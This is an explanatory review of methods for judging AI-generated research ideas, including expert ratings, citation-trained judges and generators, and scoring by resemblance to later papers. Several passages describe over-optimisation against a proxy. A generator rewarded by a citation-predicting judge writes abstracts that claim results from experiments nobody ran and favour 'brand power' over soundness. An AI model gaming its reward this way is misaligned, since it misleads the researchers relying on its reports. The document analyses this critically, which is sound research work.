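# Evaluating AI-generated research ideas: how scientific value is judged, and what happens when predicted impact becomes the goal

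## What it means to judge a research idea before the work is done

A research idea is a proposal for work that nobody has done yet. It includes a question, a reason to care about the answer, a method, and a way to tell whether the method worked. People have long had to judge such proposals in advance. Funding agencies review grant applications, observatories review requests for telescope time, and doctoral supervisors review their students' ideas. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also write research ideas, and a research field has developed to study how to tell which of these ideas are worth pursuing.

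The problem is mostly that an LLM can generate far more distinct ideas than a research group can try. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had an LLM write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing (NLP, the part of computer science that deals with human language). Only about 200 per topic remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, later paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each idea took 103 hours on average, even though the team had picked a kind of research that needs little hardware (finding better ways to word instructions to an LLM). At that rate, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to try the 200 ideas on a single topic.

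Software agents can now run some experiments on their own, which saves hours of work. But *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a test for idea generators, points out that a fluent but empty plan still uses up computing time, money and reviewers' attention, and that the later stages of an automated system cannot repair a weak question. Ideas therefore have to be chosen before the work starts, when there is the least evidence about them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research automation, calls idea generation the least verifiable stage of creating research, because one can run code and check a manuscript against its data, but the worth of an idea depends on experiments that don't exist yet.

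### What an idea looks like on the page

A research idea may be written as a single sentence or as a title and an abstract. Longer formats resemble a small grant application. Si and colleagues gave their human and machine writers the same template with seven fields: a title, the problem, why existing methods fall short, the new method, step-by-step experiments, worked examples, and a plan in case the method fails. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses a similar list, with a hypothesis and explicit claims of novelty.

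Every writer in the 2024 study received a worked example, adapted from an existing paper, that shows the level of detail expected. The problem it addresses is that LLMs state plausible falsehoods. The motivation is that a model might catch its own errors if prompted in the right way. The method has four steps: the model drafts an answer, lists questions that would check the draft, answers each question without looking at the draft, and then writes a corrected answer. The experiment plan specifies the datasets, the models and the baseline (the existing method to beat). The test case asks for politicians born in New York. The draft answer wrongly includes Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, and the checking step catches the error. The fallback plan covers what to do if the method doesn't help.

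The format of a research idea limits what a reader can judge. Readers can check whether the steps of a detailed plan fit together, which they can't do with an abstract. Writing style can also distort judgments, because a polished proposal may look like a better one. Si and colleagues therefore had an LLM rewrite all the proposals in one style. In a small check afterwards, expert readers could tell human ideas from machine ideas only half the time, no better than guessing.

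### The qualities that "good" runs together

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, borrow a definition of creativity from cognitive science that requires both novelty and value, since a novel idea without value is arbitrary and a valuable one without novelty is incremental. This is a reasonable start, but "value" includes several qualities, and in practice an idea can have some without the others.

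- *Novelty*: how far the idea departs from existing work.
- *Feasibility*: whether someone could carry it out, which only means something relative to a budget. The 2024 review form specified a typical computer science PhD student, one to two months, plenty of paid access to commercial models and few graphics processors.
- *Probability of being true*, or for a method, the probability that it works.
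- *Importance*: how much would change if it were true.
- *Likely popularity*: how much attention it would draw as a paper.

Suppose a hospital laboratory proposes to test whether the brand of plastic tube used to store blood samples overnight affects the results of a common hormone test. One technician could do the work in two weeks, and there is a fair chance that some brand does affect them. Nobody would call the study novel and few people would cite it, but if the effect is real, thousands of patients have wrong results. The same laboratory also proposes to read people's dreams from the pulse sensor in a wristwatch. That idea is new and would get a lot of attention, but it almost certainly won't work. If qualities such as novelty and feasibility were averaged into one score, the two proposals could easily tie.

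Experts do seem to average these criteria, with weights that depend on the setting. In the 2024 study, the reviewers' overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) and novelty (0.73), while feasibility barely correlated with it (0.10). By contrast, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that LLMs had derived from the scientists' own papers, and to say how willing they would be to pursue each one. A hypothesis's rated probability of being true predicted willingness best, with more than twice the weight of either novelty or feasibility. The results may differ because judging whether an idea is good is not the same as deciding whether to spend a year on it, but the studies also covered different fields, so the cause is uncertain.

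### Where evidence about an idea comes from

Citations are the last evidence to arrive. They build up over years after publication and reflect the judgement of later authors, who had their own reasons for mentioning a paper. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a community's long-run verdict and defines an idea's potential impact as its expected total citations over all future years. A newly generated idea has no citations, so using them to judge a proposal means predicting them. The available evidence also varies by field. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that parts of computer science have public peer reviews to learn from, while quantum research has little beyond online votes for papers.

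Resemblance to later papers can be measured somewhat sooner. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write proposals based on the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared these with what researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. This comparison shows what researchers chose to work on, but not whether they chose well. A proposal with no counterpart might be a bad idea or one that everybody missed.

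Experts can rate a research idea in under an hour; reviewers in the 2024 study spent 32 minutes on each. The ratings are forecasts by a handful of specialists, and they depend on each specialist's own views. Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses closer to their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel.

A head-to-head choice, in which the judge picks one of two ideas, is just as quick, and the judge doesn't have to decide what a 6 out of 10 means. Fan and colleagues collected 15 such choices from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms, and some of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pair. Other evidence can be put in the same format. For example, when two papers have different citation counts, the more cited one can be treated as the winner.

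Results after execution take weeks or months to obtain, and they come closest to measuring the world rather than people's opinions of it. But they can still depend on human judgment. In the 2025 execution study, the outcome was again a set of ratings, given by 58 reviewers who could see the finished experiments. Results also depend on who does the work. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a comparison of AI-generated and human economics papers, found almost no correlation (0.098) between the quality of a paper's idea and the quality of its execution. A project may therefore fail because the idea was bad or because a good idea was poorly executed.

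### Accuracy, correlation and the limit set by disagreement

The most common score for a judge, human or machine, is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the idea that ranks higher on a reference measure. That measure might be citations, an expert's choice or an experimental result. Guessing gives 50%. The same calculation can show how often two reviewers agree. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) uses it this way for astronomers who rank one another's requests for time on a radio telescope. A value of 1 means that two reviewers order every pair the same way, and 0 means that they order every pair in opposite ways.

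Accuracy figures can mislead unless the reader knows how the test was scored and how its pairs were chosen. LLMs sometimes favour whichever idea comes first, so careful tests show each pair in both orders. If a judge gets credit only for being right both times, independent guessing scores 25%, and always picking the first idea scores zero. Tong and colleagues use a consistency check of this kind, which presumably explains why one small off-the-shelf model scored only 5.3%. Pairs that set the best quarter of ideas against the worst quarter are easier to judge than close calls, so accuracies from different tests can't be compared directly.

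*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, pairwise accuracy on random pairs is exactly ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 therefore means picking the right idea about 60% of the time, and even a correlation of 0.5 means picking the wrong one about a third of the time.

Experts disagree a good deal about research ideas, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalyzed the novelty ratings from the 2024 study by Si and colleagues and found that two experts gave an idea the same score 19.6% of the time. Their scores differed by an average of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. Si and colleagues had also split the reviewers into halves and checked whether one half's best and worst ideas matched the other's. Agreement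 was 56.1%, compared with 66.0% in a similar check on finished papers at a large AI conference.

*Navigating Ideation Space* concludes that no automated method should be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other. That seems too strict. Suppose every pair of ideas has a right answer and each reviewer finds it 70% of the time, independently. Two reviewers then agree when both are right (0.49) or both wrong (0.09), which is 58% of the time. A judge who is always right would agree with a single reviewer on 70% of pairs. The agreement rate between two reviewers is therefore what one more reviewer would achieve, and a better judge can exceed it. The highest achievable agreement rises further when the target is an average of several people's judgments, as *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) works out for the marking of school essays.

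All of this assumes that disagreement is noise around a right answer. If researchers instead want different things from research, as the opposed choices in quantum algorithms suggest, then a judge that perfectly matches the average has learned only the majority's taste.

### Proxies

Ideally, evaluators would measure an idea's scientific value, meaning whether pursuing it would yield true, new and important knowledge or a method that works. Nobody can measure that in advance, so every score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Anyone relying on a score needs to know whether it has been checked against the scientific value it stands for.

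Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, surveyed methods for evaluating automated research and sorted them into five levels by the strength of the claim they can support. The first level is surface plausibility, meaning that the output looks like research. The second is correctness on a defined task, the third is evidence that the process was sound, and the fourth is agreement with human judgement or practical benefit. The fifth is an actual scientific contribution. Most of the work they classified is at the second level, and they describe the fifth as a direction for future evaluations. They present the levels as a guide to interpretation, not a validated scale.

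The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes an example of an unchecked proxy. AI Idea Bench, a test built from 3,495 published papers, scores the feasibility of a generated plan by the citation counts of papers related to its steps. Those counts measure how influential the papers are, so a plan that joins two famous methods could score well even if the methods don't work together. Zhang and colleagues found no independent check of these scores against judgements of whether the steps were feasible. They also report a case where two proxies were almost unrelated. On a set of machine learning competitions, ratings of how novel a method was had a correlation of −0.06 with how well it performed. Selecting for novelty there would not have improved performance, though the novelty ratings could still be right, since a new method can fail.

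### Three views

One way to judge an idea early is to predict how the research community will receive it. Citations are free to collect, exist for millions of papers, and pool far more opinions than any panel, so a model trained on them might learn what experienced researchers know about which work lasts. Scoring an idea by its resemblance to later papers is a similar approach. A second way is to ask experts, on the grounds that they can assess the particular idea now and rate its novelty separately from its chance of being true. A third is to carry out the work before judging the idea. Supporters of this approach cite the 2025 execution study, in which ratings given before the work correlated only weakly with ratings given after it.

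The camps' complaints about one another are that citations measure attention, experts disagree, and execution is too slow to apply to thousands of ideas. The deeper disagreements are about facts that one could in principle settle. One important question is whether an LLM could stand in for the expert, which would make expert judgement nearly as easy to apply at scale as citations. Another is whether citations and approval go to ideas that turn out to be true, or mainly to fashionable ones. A proxy that ranks existing ideas tolerably well may also stop working once a system generates ideas to score highly on it, which researchers call over-optimisation. And a judge that reliably picks whatever looks likely to succeed might, if used across a whole field, leave the field working on fewer topics.

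## The view that citations can teach a model which ideas matter

People who favour citations point out that a single review can be arbitrary, since the reviewer may be tired, dislike the method, or know little about the topic. A citation count combines the decisions of many researchers over several years, all made with the finished work available. Tong and colleagues connect this argument to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that taste need not be arbitrary, because the combined opinion of qualified critics can supply a standard. Kant described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how other people would judge. On this view, the scientific community judges work by reusing or ignoring it, and citations record those choices.

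Good judgement about research takes years to acquire, and even experienced researchers tend to have it in only a few areas. If a model could learn it from citations, a laboratory could get a reasonable opinion on ideas outside its own specialty.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss work that other researchers later use. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,365 machine learning papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere, then analysed the 1,000 most cited. Within that set, reviewers had given the 100 most cited papers an average rating of 5.32 out of 10 and the 100 least cited 5.06, although the first group later received about 35 times as many citations. Across all 1,000 papers, reviewers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with later citations, compared with 0.78 for a model the team trained on citations. The comparison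 favours the model because the reviewers weren't asked to predict citations. The gap could also reflect a fault in citations rather than in the reviewers' judgment. Rasool and colleagues treat citations as a noisy proxy for attention, not as a measure of rigour or novelty.

*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) was an early attempt to forecast the impact of ideas rather than existing papers. Gu and Krenn used 21 million papers to build a network of concepts from optics and quantum physics, linking two concepts if a paper mentioned both. A neural network then forecast which unlinked pairs would collect many citations within three years. In most of their tests, it ranked a pair that did so above a pair that didn't more than 90% of the time. But much of that success came from forecasting which pairs anyone would study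 at all. Among new pairs that researchers did study, it could tell the highly cited from the barely cited only about 67% of the time. Its top suggestion was to combine "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn describe as a very high-risk bet.

### Building a judge from citation counts

Tong and colleagues instead use the text of papers, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rule gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The team first pairs papers and uses citation counts to label the more-cited one in each pair. They then train a model to predict which paper that is, and use its judgments to reward another model for the new ideas it generates.

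The method rests on the team's definition of impact as expected total citations. With cₜ(p) for the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, the formula is:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

This sum can be infinite, for instance if a paper receives one citation a year forever. The team therefore compares the running totals of two papers. Paper a has more impact than paper b if a's total minus b's settles at a positive number or grows without limit. In practice, they use each paper's citation count on the day they look it up. The definition does not refer to whether a paper's claims are true.

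The training data come from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a free online archive that is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science. Raw citation counts would mostly reflect age and field, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. So the team pairs papers from the same subfield and a similar date. It keeps a pair only if the counts differ by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the larger count. For example, papers with 30 and 20 citations can be paired, but papers with 100 and 75 can't, because they would need to differ by at least 30. This gives 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

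The team's judge, called Scientific Judge, is given the titles, abstracts and publication dates of both papers and has to pick the one with more citations. It writes out some reasoning and then answers A or B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each pair, the training procedure samples eight answers and makes those that scored above the average more likely. A pair that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, therefore has no effect on it. The team trained eight open models of different sizes this way. The most accurate has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

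### Building a generator from the judge

A newly generated idea has no citation count to reward, so the trained judge fills the gap. The generator, Scientific Thinker, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. It does this several times for the same paper, and the judge compares every follow-up with every other, as in a round-robin chess tournament. The reward for idea i in a group of G ideas is its win rate:

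rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over every other idea j

Here s(i, j) is 1 if the judge picks idea i over idea j, and 0 if it picks j.

Suppose the starting paper reports that chatbots give worse medical advice in long conversations, and the generator writes four follow-ups. Idea A is a general training method that prevents the decline on any task. Idea B is a benchmark of long conversations. Idea C is a study of which kinds of advice suffer most, and idea D repeats the original experiment with more patients. Four ideas need six comparisons, which might go like this:

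| Idea | Picked over | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, general training method | B, C, D | 3/3 = 1 |
| B, benchmark | C, D | 2/3 |
| C, study of kinds of advice | D | 1/3 |
| D, repeat experiment | none | 0 |

Training then makes proposals like A and B more likely and proposals like C and D less likely. The judge's picks don't have to be consistent. If it picked D over A and the other five results stayed the same, A and B would each score 2/3, and C and D would each score 1/3.

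The average reward is always one half, because each comparison produces exactly one win. The rewards therefore don't measure the quality of the group as a whole, and the best of four hopeless ideas still earns a full point. The team accepts this because it considers comparing two ideas easier and more reliable than scoring one. In the actual training, each group had eight ideas, so each of the 4,000 starting papers required 28 comparisons. A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, supplied the rewards.

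### How well the judge predicts citations

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing scores about 25%. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs that it had not seen in training. If each order were counted separately, as is usual, its accuracy would be between 82.7% and 91.4%, depending on how many of its failures were answers that changed with the order.

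The best general-purpose model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6%. The trained judge's lead over it is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The judge did better in mathematics (89.7% against 84.8%) and physics (81.2% against 77.4%), but GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), as did two other general-purpose models. The judge's lead also seems to be shrinking. In the first figures on Tong and colleagues' project page, from March 2026, the judge scored 80.6% and the best general-purpose model of the time scored 75.7%, though the test has changed somewhat since then. The stronger evidence for the method is that a fairly small open model gained 13 points from citation data alone, and that accuracy kept rising with more data and larger models.

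Several further tests check whether the judge learned something that holds beyond its training data. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period and fields as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| All fields, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
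| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The 2025 papers matter most, because for older papers the model may remember what happened. In one example the team prints, the judge correctly picks Open3D, a software library from 2018, but its reasoning mentions that Open3D had over 10,000 citations by 2025, so it was remembering the outcome rather than predicting it. The team therefore also tested 194 pairs of papers published after the underlying model's release, which can't have been in its original training data. On those pairs the score rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory doesn't explain the gain.

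The weakness of these newer papers is that they have had little time to collect citations. When the team counted their citations on 22 July 2026, the oldest had been out for less than 19 months and the youngest for about seven. The test therefore measures which papers get noticed quickly, although the definition of impact sums over all future years. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers collect few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

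The results across fields are mixed. After training on computer science alone, the 30-billion-parameter model improved in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, well short of the 81.2% it reached when physics was in the training data. An older model of similar size reached 79.1% in physics after training on computer science alone, compared with 79.4% when trained on all fields. The team concludes that different disciplines share patterns of scientific value, but part of the gain may have little to do with science. An answer that changes when the pair is reversed counts as wrong, so a model can improve a lot by learning to give the same answer in both orders. That must explain much of the improvement in the smallest model, which started far below random guessing. How much it explains in the larger ones is unclear. The biology result is weak evidence either way, since a gain of 5.6 points on 160 pairs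 is only nine pairs.

### Value or popularity

A judge trained on citations might have learned what makes research valuable or only what makes it popular. The team's main reply is that its judge also predicts other signals and its gains remain when the obvious shortcuts are unavailable.

One of these signals is the ratings that reviewers gave to submissions at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Reviewers are supposed to assess quality, but the score of 88.5% is weaker evidence for value than it looks because the pairs were very easy. The team dropped submissions on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only those from the top and bottom tenth of the ratings. In a typical pair, the papers were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. One printed example pairs a celebrated theoretical paper on neural networks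 with a rejected paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, tested the citation-trained judge on an independent benchmark with closer pairs. It scored 60.6% on citations but only 51.6% on review outcomes, where chance is 50%.

The other signal, the Altmetric score, adds up mentions in social media, news, policy documents, patents and blogs. The team describes it as a measure of attention, not scientific quality. A model could predict these scores fairly well by judging value, if good research attracts attention, or well by judging popularity, whether or not the research is good. The 86.3% result fits both explanations equally. A more useful test would use pairs in which the less cited paper turned out to be right and the more cited one wrong. Whether citations go to findings that replicate is a separate empirical question.

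The controls rule out some simple shortcuts. One uses 541 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair share a computer science professor as an author and come from the same three months and subfield, so the judge can't succeed by recognising a famous laboratory. Another uses 245 pairs matched closely in topic, measured by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets. This is good evidence that the judge responds to something in the particular paper, but that could still be popularity, because one professor can write both a fashionable paper and an unfashionable one on the same topic. The team says its controls can't remove every bias in citations.

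The reasoning that the judge writes before each answer suggests that it favors popular work. It picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a tool for extracting information from scientific text, and gave the report's "brand power" as a reason. It also picked a report on a leading chatbot model over a paper with formally verified proofs, and the team's comment praises the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". Both answers were correct, since the question was about citations. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer, but this reasoning is at least what one would expect from a model rewarded for forecasting attention.

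In one of the printed mistakes, the 30-billion-parameter judge compared a paper presenting a new benchmark and a new method with an overview of the latest version of YOLO, a popular system for detecting objects in images. It picked the benchmark paper, partly because overviews of model updates usually get fewer citations than new methods. The overview had more citations, so the answer counted as wrong, though an expert might have defended it as a judgement of scientific value. During training, answers like this one receive no reward, and the model becomes less likely to give them.

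### What the generator's win rates measure

The team tested its generator on 200 starting papers from the first seven months of 2025 and 200 from the last five. For each paper, the trained and untrained versions of the generator each wrote a follow-up idea, and three large models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which was better. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time on the earlier papers and 83.0% on the later ones. Against ideas from the three large models, the generator's average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models voted in these comparisons, which if anything probably worked against the generator, since models tend to favour their own writing.

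The voters were asked which of two papers has the higher citation count, the same question the judge receives in training. The win rates therefore show that the generator learned to write abstracts that language models expect to be highly cited. In defence of this test, Tong and colleagues report that the majority vote of the three models correctly judges 84.4% of pairs of published papers. That is a fair reason to trust the vote on published papers, but generated abstracts are a different kind of text. The instructions ask for an abstract "as if you were writing it for a typical academic paper", and typical abstracts report results, so the generated ones describe gains in accuracy from experiments that nobody has run. The generator can claim whatever results sound best because it has no real findings to report, whereas published abstracts have at least some connection to what happened in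 the laboratory.

One example starts from a paper which found that a common way of training models to reason mostly amplifies what they can already do. The untrained generator's idea was to widen the model's range of solutions before this training begins. The trained generator's idea was to add a bonus for unlikely but promising solutions during the training. All three voters chose the bonus. According to the team's summary, their reasons were that it was more elegant and "better-branded" (Gemini 3 Pro), that it would be adopted faster because it needs less work to try (GLM-5), and that it was more widely reusable (GPT-5.2). These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but none of them concerns whether the bonus would work.

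To measure how much the citation data contributed, the team trained the generator again with rewards from the 4-billion-parameter model as it was before any citation training. This generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time on the earlier starting papers and 70.5% on the later ones. Most of the improvement over an even split (23 points out of 31.5 on the earlier papers) therefore came from optimising against an ordinary language model's predictions of what would be cited. Using the real citation record added 8.5 points on the earlier papers and 12.5 on the later ones, which is worthwhile but only part of the headline improvement.

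Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models, that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally, and that the win rates may not reflect the ideas' actual potential. They propose carrying out some of the ideas as a next step. They also grant that taste may include more than predicting impact, such as judging whether an experiment is feasible or recognising an unusual idea. Titles and abstracts, they add, leave out useful context. They recommend that such systems assist human judgement and not replace it.

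Other researchers already use the judge to measure the quality of research proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) evaluates a system that writes such proposals. Each one is paired with a reconstruction of a proposal that the US National Science Foundation funded, and the 30-billion-parameter judge predicts which of the two would lead to more citations. The system's score is the share of comparisons its proposals win. The judge was trained only on pairs of papers, so this use assumes that its skill carries over to proposals.

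### A second system, with a different result

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) built a much simpler forecaster. An existing language model converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network uses these numbers and the publication date to predict the paper's impact after one, two, three, four and five years. The network trains in about five minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas Tong and colleagues' largest judges needed 128 processors.

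One version of MIRAI predicts citations and another predicts PageRank, the measure Google originally used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a citation more weight when it comes from a paper that is itself well cited. This is arguably closer to Hume's standard, which depended on qualified judges, than a plain count that treats every citing author alike. PageRank is also harder to predict. For papers from 2021, the rank correlation between forecast and outcome after five years was 0.62 for citations and 0.47 for PageRank. If scores follow a bell curve, the forecasts would order a random pair of papers correctly about 72% of the time for citations and 66% for PageRank. Some of this accuracy comes from differences in how much fields cite, because Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust for field. Their forecasts improve as the horizon gets longer, which they attribute to noise in early citation counts.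 This supports the claim that the community's long-run verdict is more than luck.

Simple training on citations also produced better forecasts than prompting a general-purpose model. On 62,555 papers from early 2024, MIRAI's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with citations two years later, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o's. Li and Jacobson used older language models for this comparison because newer ones' training data might have included the outcomes, so we can infer little from it about current models.

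Nearly all of the twenty papers from the year to April 2026 that MIRAI predicts will be cited most by 2031 announce a new AI model, such as Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 or Kimi K2. The forecasts may well be accurate, because researchers cite a model whenever they use it. But they would be little help to someone choosing a project. These papers earn their citations through a working product that took a large company's money and staff to build, and a proposal to build one would be neither new nor feasible for most laboratories. A paper's citations depend on its idea, its execution, its authors' resources and whatever it gave other people to use. A model that learns from papers can't easily separate these factors, and it has only the idea to go on when it scores one that hasn't been carried out.

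Li and Jacobson generated ideas by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, write an abstract that built on one influential older paper and one promising recent paper. They did this 32 times, and MIRAI selected the candidate with the highest predicted impact. They stopped at 32 because a larger pool might contain candidates that score well for superficial reasons. For comparison, they ran one version in which Haiku itself chose the recent papers and the winning candidate, and another with a random recent paper and no selection. GPT-5.4 then compared the results in 300 trials. It saw each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if its answer changed with the order.

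Ideas selected by MIRAI beat unselected ones in 48.3% of comparisons and lost in 36.0%, with the rest tied. GPT-5.4 rated them higher on significance and slightly higher on clarity, but found no difference in novelty or technical soundness. This is roughly what one would expect from a selector that has learned only about citations. In direct comparisons, Haiku's selections beat MIRAI's by 62.0% to 22.0% and scored higher on all four criteria.

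This seems to conflict with the results of Tong and colleagues, where rewards from a citation-trained judge worked better than rewards from an ordinary language model. The ordinary model there was much smaller than Haiku, which may partly explain the difference. The evaluators' instructions also differed. In the earlier work, evaluators had to pick the idea that would be cited more, which clearly favored citation training. GPT-5.4 had to rate novelty, soundness, significance and clarity before choosing a winner, and another language model would probably rate these similarly. When MIRAI itself was the evaluator, it ranked its own selections above Haiku's 96.3% of the time, so each selector did best with the evaluator most like it.

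Li and Jacobson suggest following the generated abstracts over time to see which get more citations. Someone would first have to do the studies the abstracts describe.

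## Scoring ideas by whether later papers resemble them

In a *time-split* test, the evaluator gives an idea generator only the literature from before a chosen cutoff date, then checks whether its ideas resemble papers published afterwards. Investors test trading strategies on old prices in much the same way.

Scoring ideas this way is attractive because nobody has to judge them. A later paper shows that some researchers thought the question worth months of work, and usually that the work went well enough to write up. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* calls resemblance a "verifiable surrogate" for quality and offers some support from experts. Training a model on proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers raised its proposals' resemblance to 2025 papers by 10.6%. Graduate students with reviewing experience then compared 60 of its proposals with proposals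 reconstructed from published papers on the same questions. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. So the trained model writes respectable proposals, but this comparison doesn't show whether the proposals that most resemble later papers are the best.

### Keeping the later papers out of the training data

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting what a generator can search isn't enough. Like a citation-trained judge, a generator may recall later papers from its training data instead of predicting them, so that data should end before the first paper that counts as "future". For the newest models, this leaves only a few months of papers to test on. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) used papers from May to September 2026 and excluded any that one of its models could recall from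 the title alone.

Exposure to the test papers during training seems to have made little difference in two studies. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that overlap between the training data and the test period made no substantial difference to scores on *PreScience*, a forecasting benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers. In IdeaTaste, the comparison of AI proposals with 2026 papers, Zhong and colleagues split the papers at the date when one model's training data ended. The model did about equally well before and after that date, relative to how often human papers matched one another.

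### How HindSight scores an idea

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and collected 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from then until December 2025. The language model Llama 3.3 produced two sets of 100 ideas, one by starting from a published paper and searching the earlier literature, and the other from only the name of a topic.

The scoring has four steps:

1. A model called SPECTER2 converts each idea, and each later paper's title and abstract, into a list of 768 numbers (an *embedding*). Texts on related subjects get similar lists.
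2. For each idea, the program finds the 20 most similar later papers and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.
3. Each remaining paper p gets an impact score, h(p) = 0.6 × ĉ(p) + 0.4 × v(p). Here ĉ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most cited gets 1. The venue term v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences, and 0 if it didn't.
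4. The idea's score is the highest h among its remaining papers, or 0 if there are none.

Suppose the most cited paper in the collection has 10,000 citations and the least cited has none. An idea for making image generators follow rough sketches has three close papers:

| Later paper | Similarity | Citations | Leading conference | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.975 | 400 | yes | 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 = 0.424 |
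| B | 0.965 | 2,000 | no | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.120 |
| C | 0.950 | 6,000 | yes | none, too dissimilar |

The idea scores 0.424. Another idea, for running image generators on a new kind of optical chip, scores 0 because no later paper has a similarity to it above 0.94. It would get the same score whether it was hopeless or ten years early.

Jiang also had a different language model rate every idea from 1 to 10. The two methods gave very different pictures:

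| | Ideas based on literature | Ideas from a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at least one later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| Overall rating by the language model | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Novelty rating by the language model | 6.68 | 7.11 |

Novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the HindSight scores for the 100 literature-based ideas. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. For the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

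Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023, six months past the test's cutoff, so the model may have learned from the earliest "future" papers. A safety margin would require the training data to end before the cutoff, yet Jiang describes these six months as one. One of Jiang's examples of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so it may well have been in the training data. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, though, so this overlap doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

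### What the HindSight score measures

The median of 0.403 suggests that the venue term accounts for most of the score. To reach that score on citations alone, a paper would need about two-thirds as many citations as the most cited paper in the collection, which very few papers can have. The typical literature-based idea almost certainly matched a conference paper with around 0.5% as many citations as the most cited paper. If citations had contributed nothing, the two means would correspond to 74% and 30% of ideas having a match at a leading conference. The score is therefore close to a binary measure of whether any conference paper is similar to the idea.

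Taking the maximum also favours ideas in crowded areas. The literature-based ideas had 9.0 matches on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. Suppose one in five papers in the collection appeared at a leading conference and matches are random. An idea with nine matches then has an 87% chance of including a conference paper, and an idea with three has a 49% chance. The idea with nine matches will usually score higher even if it's no better.

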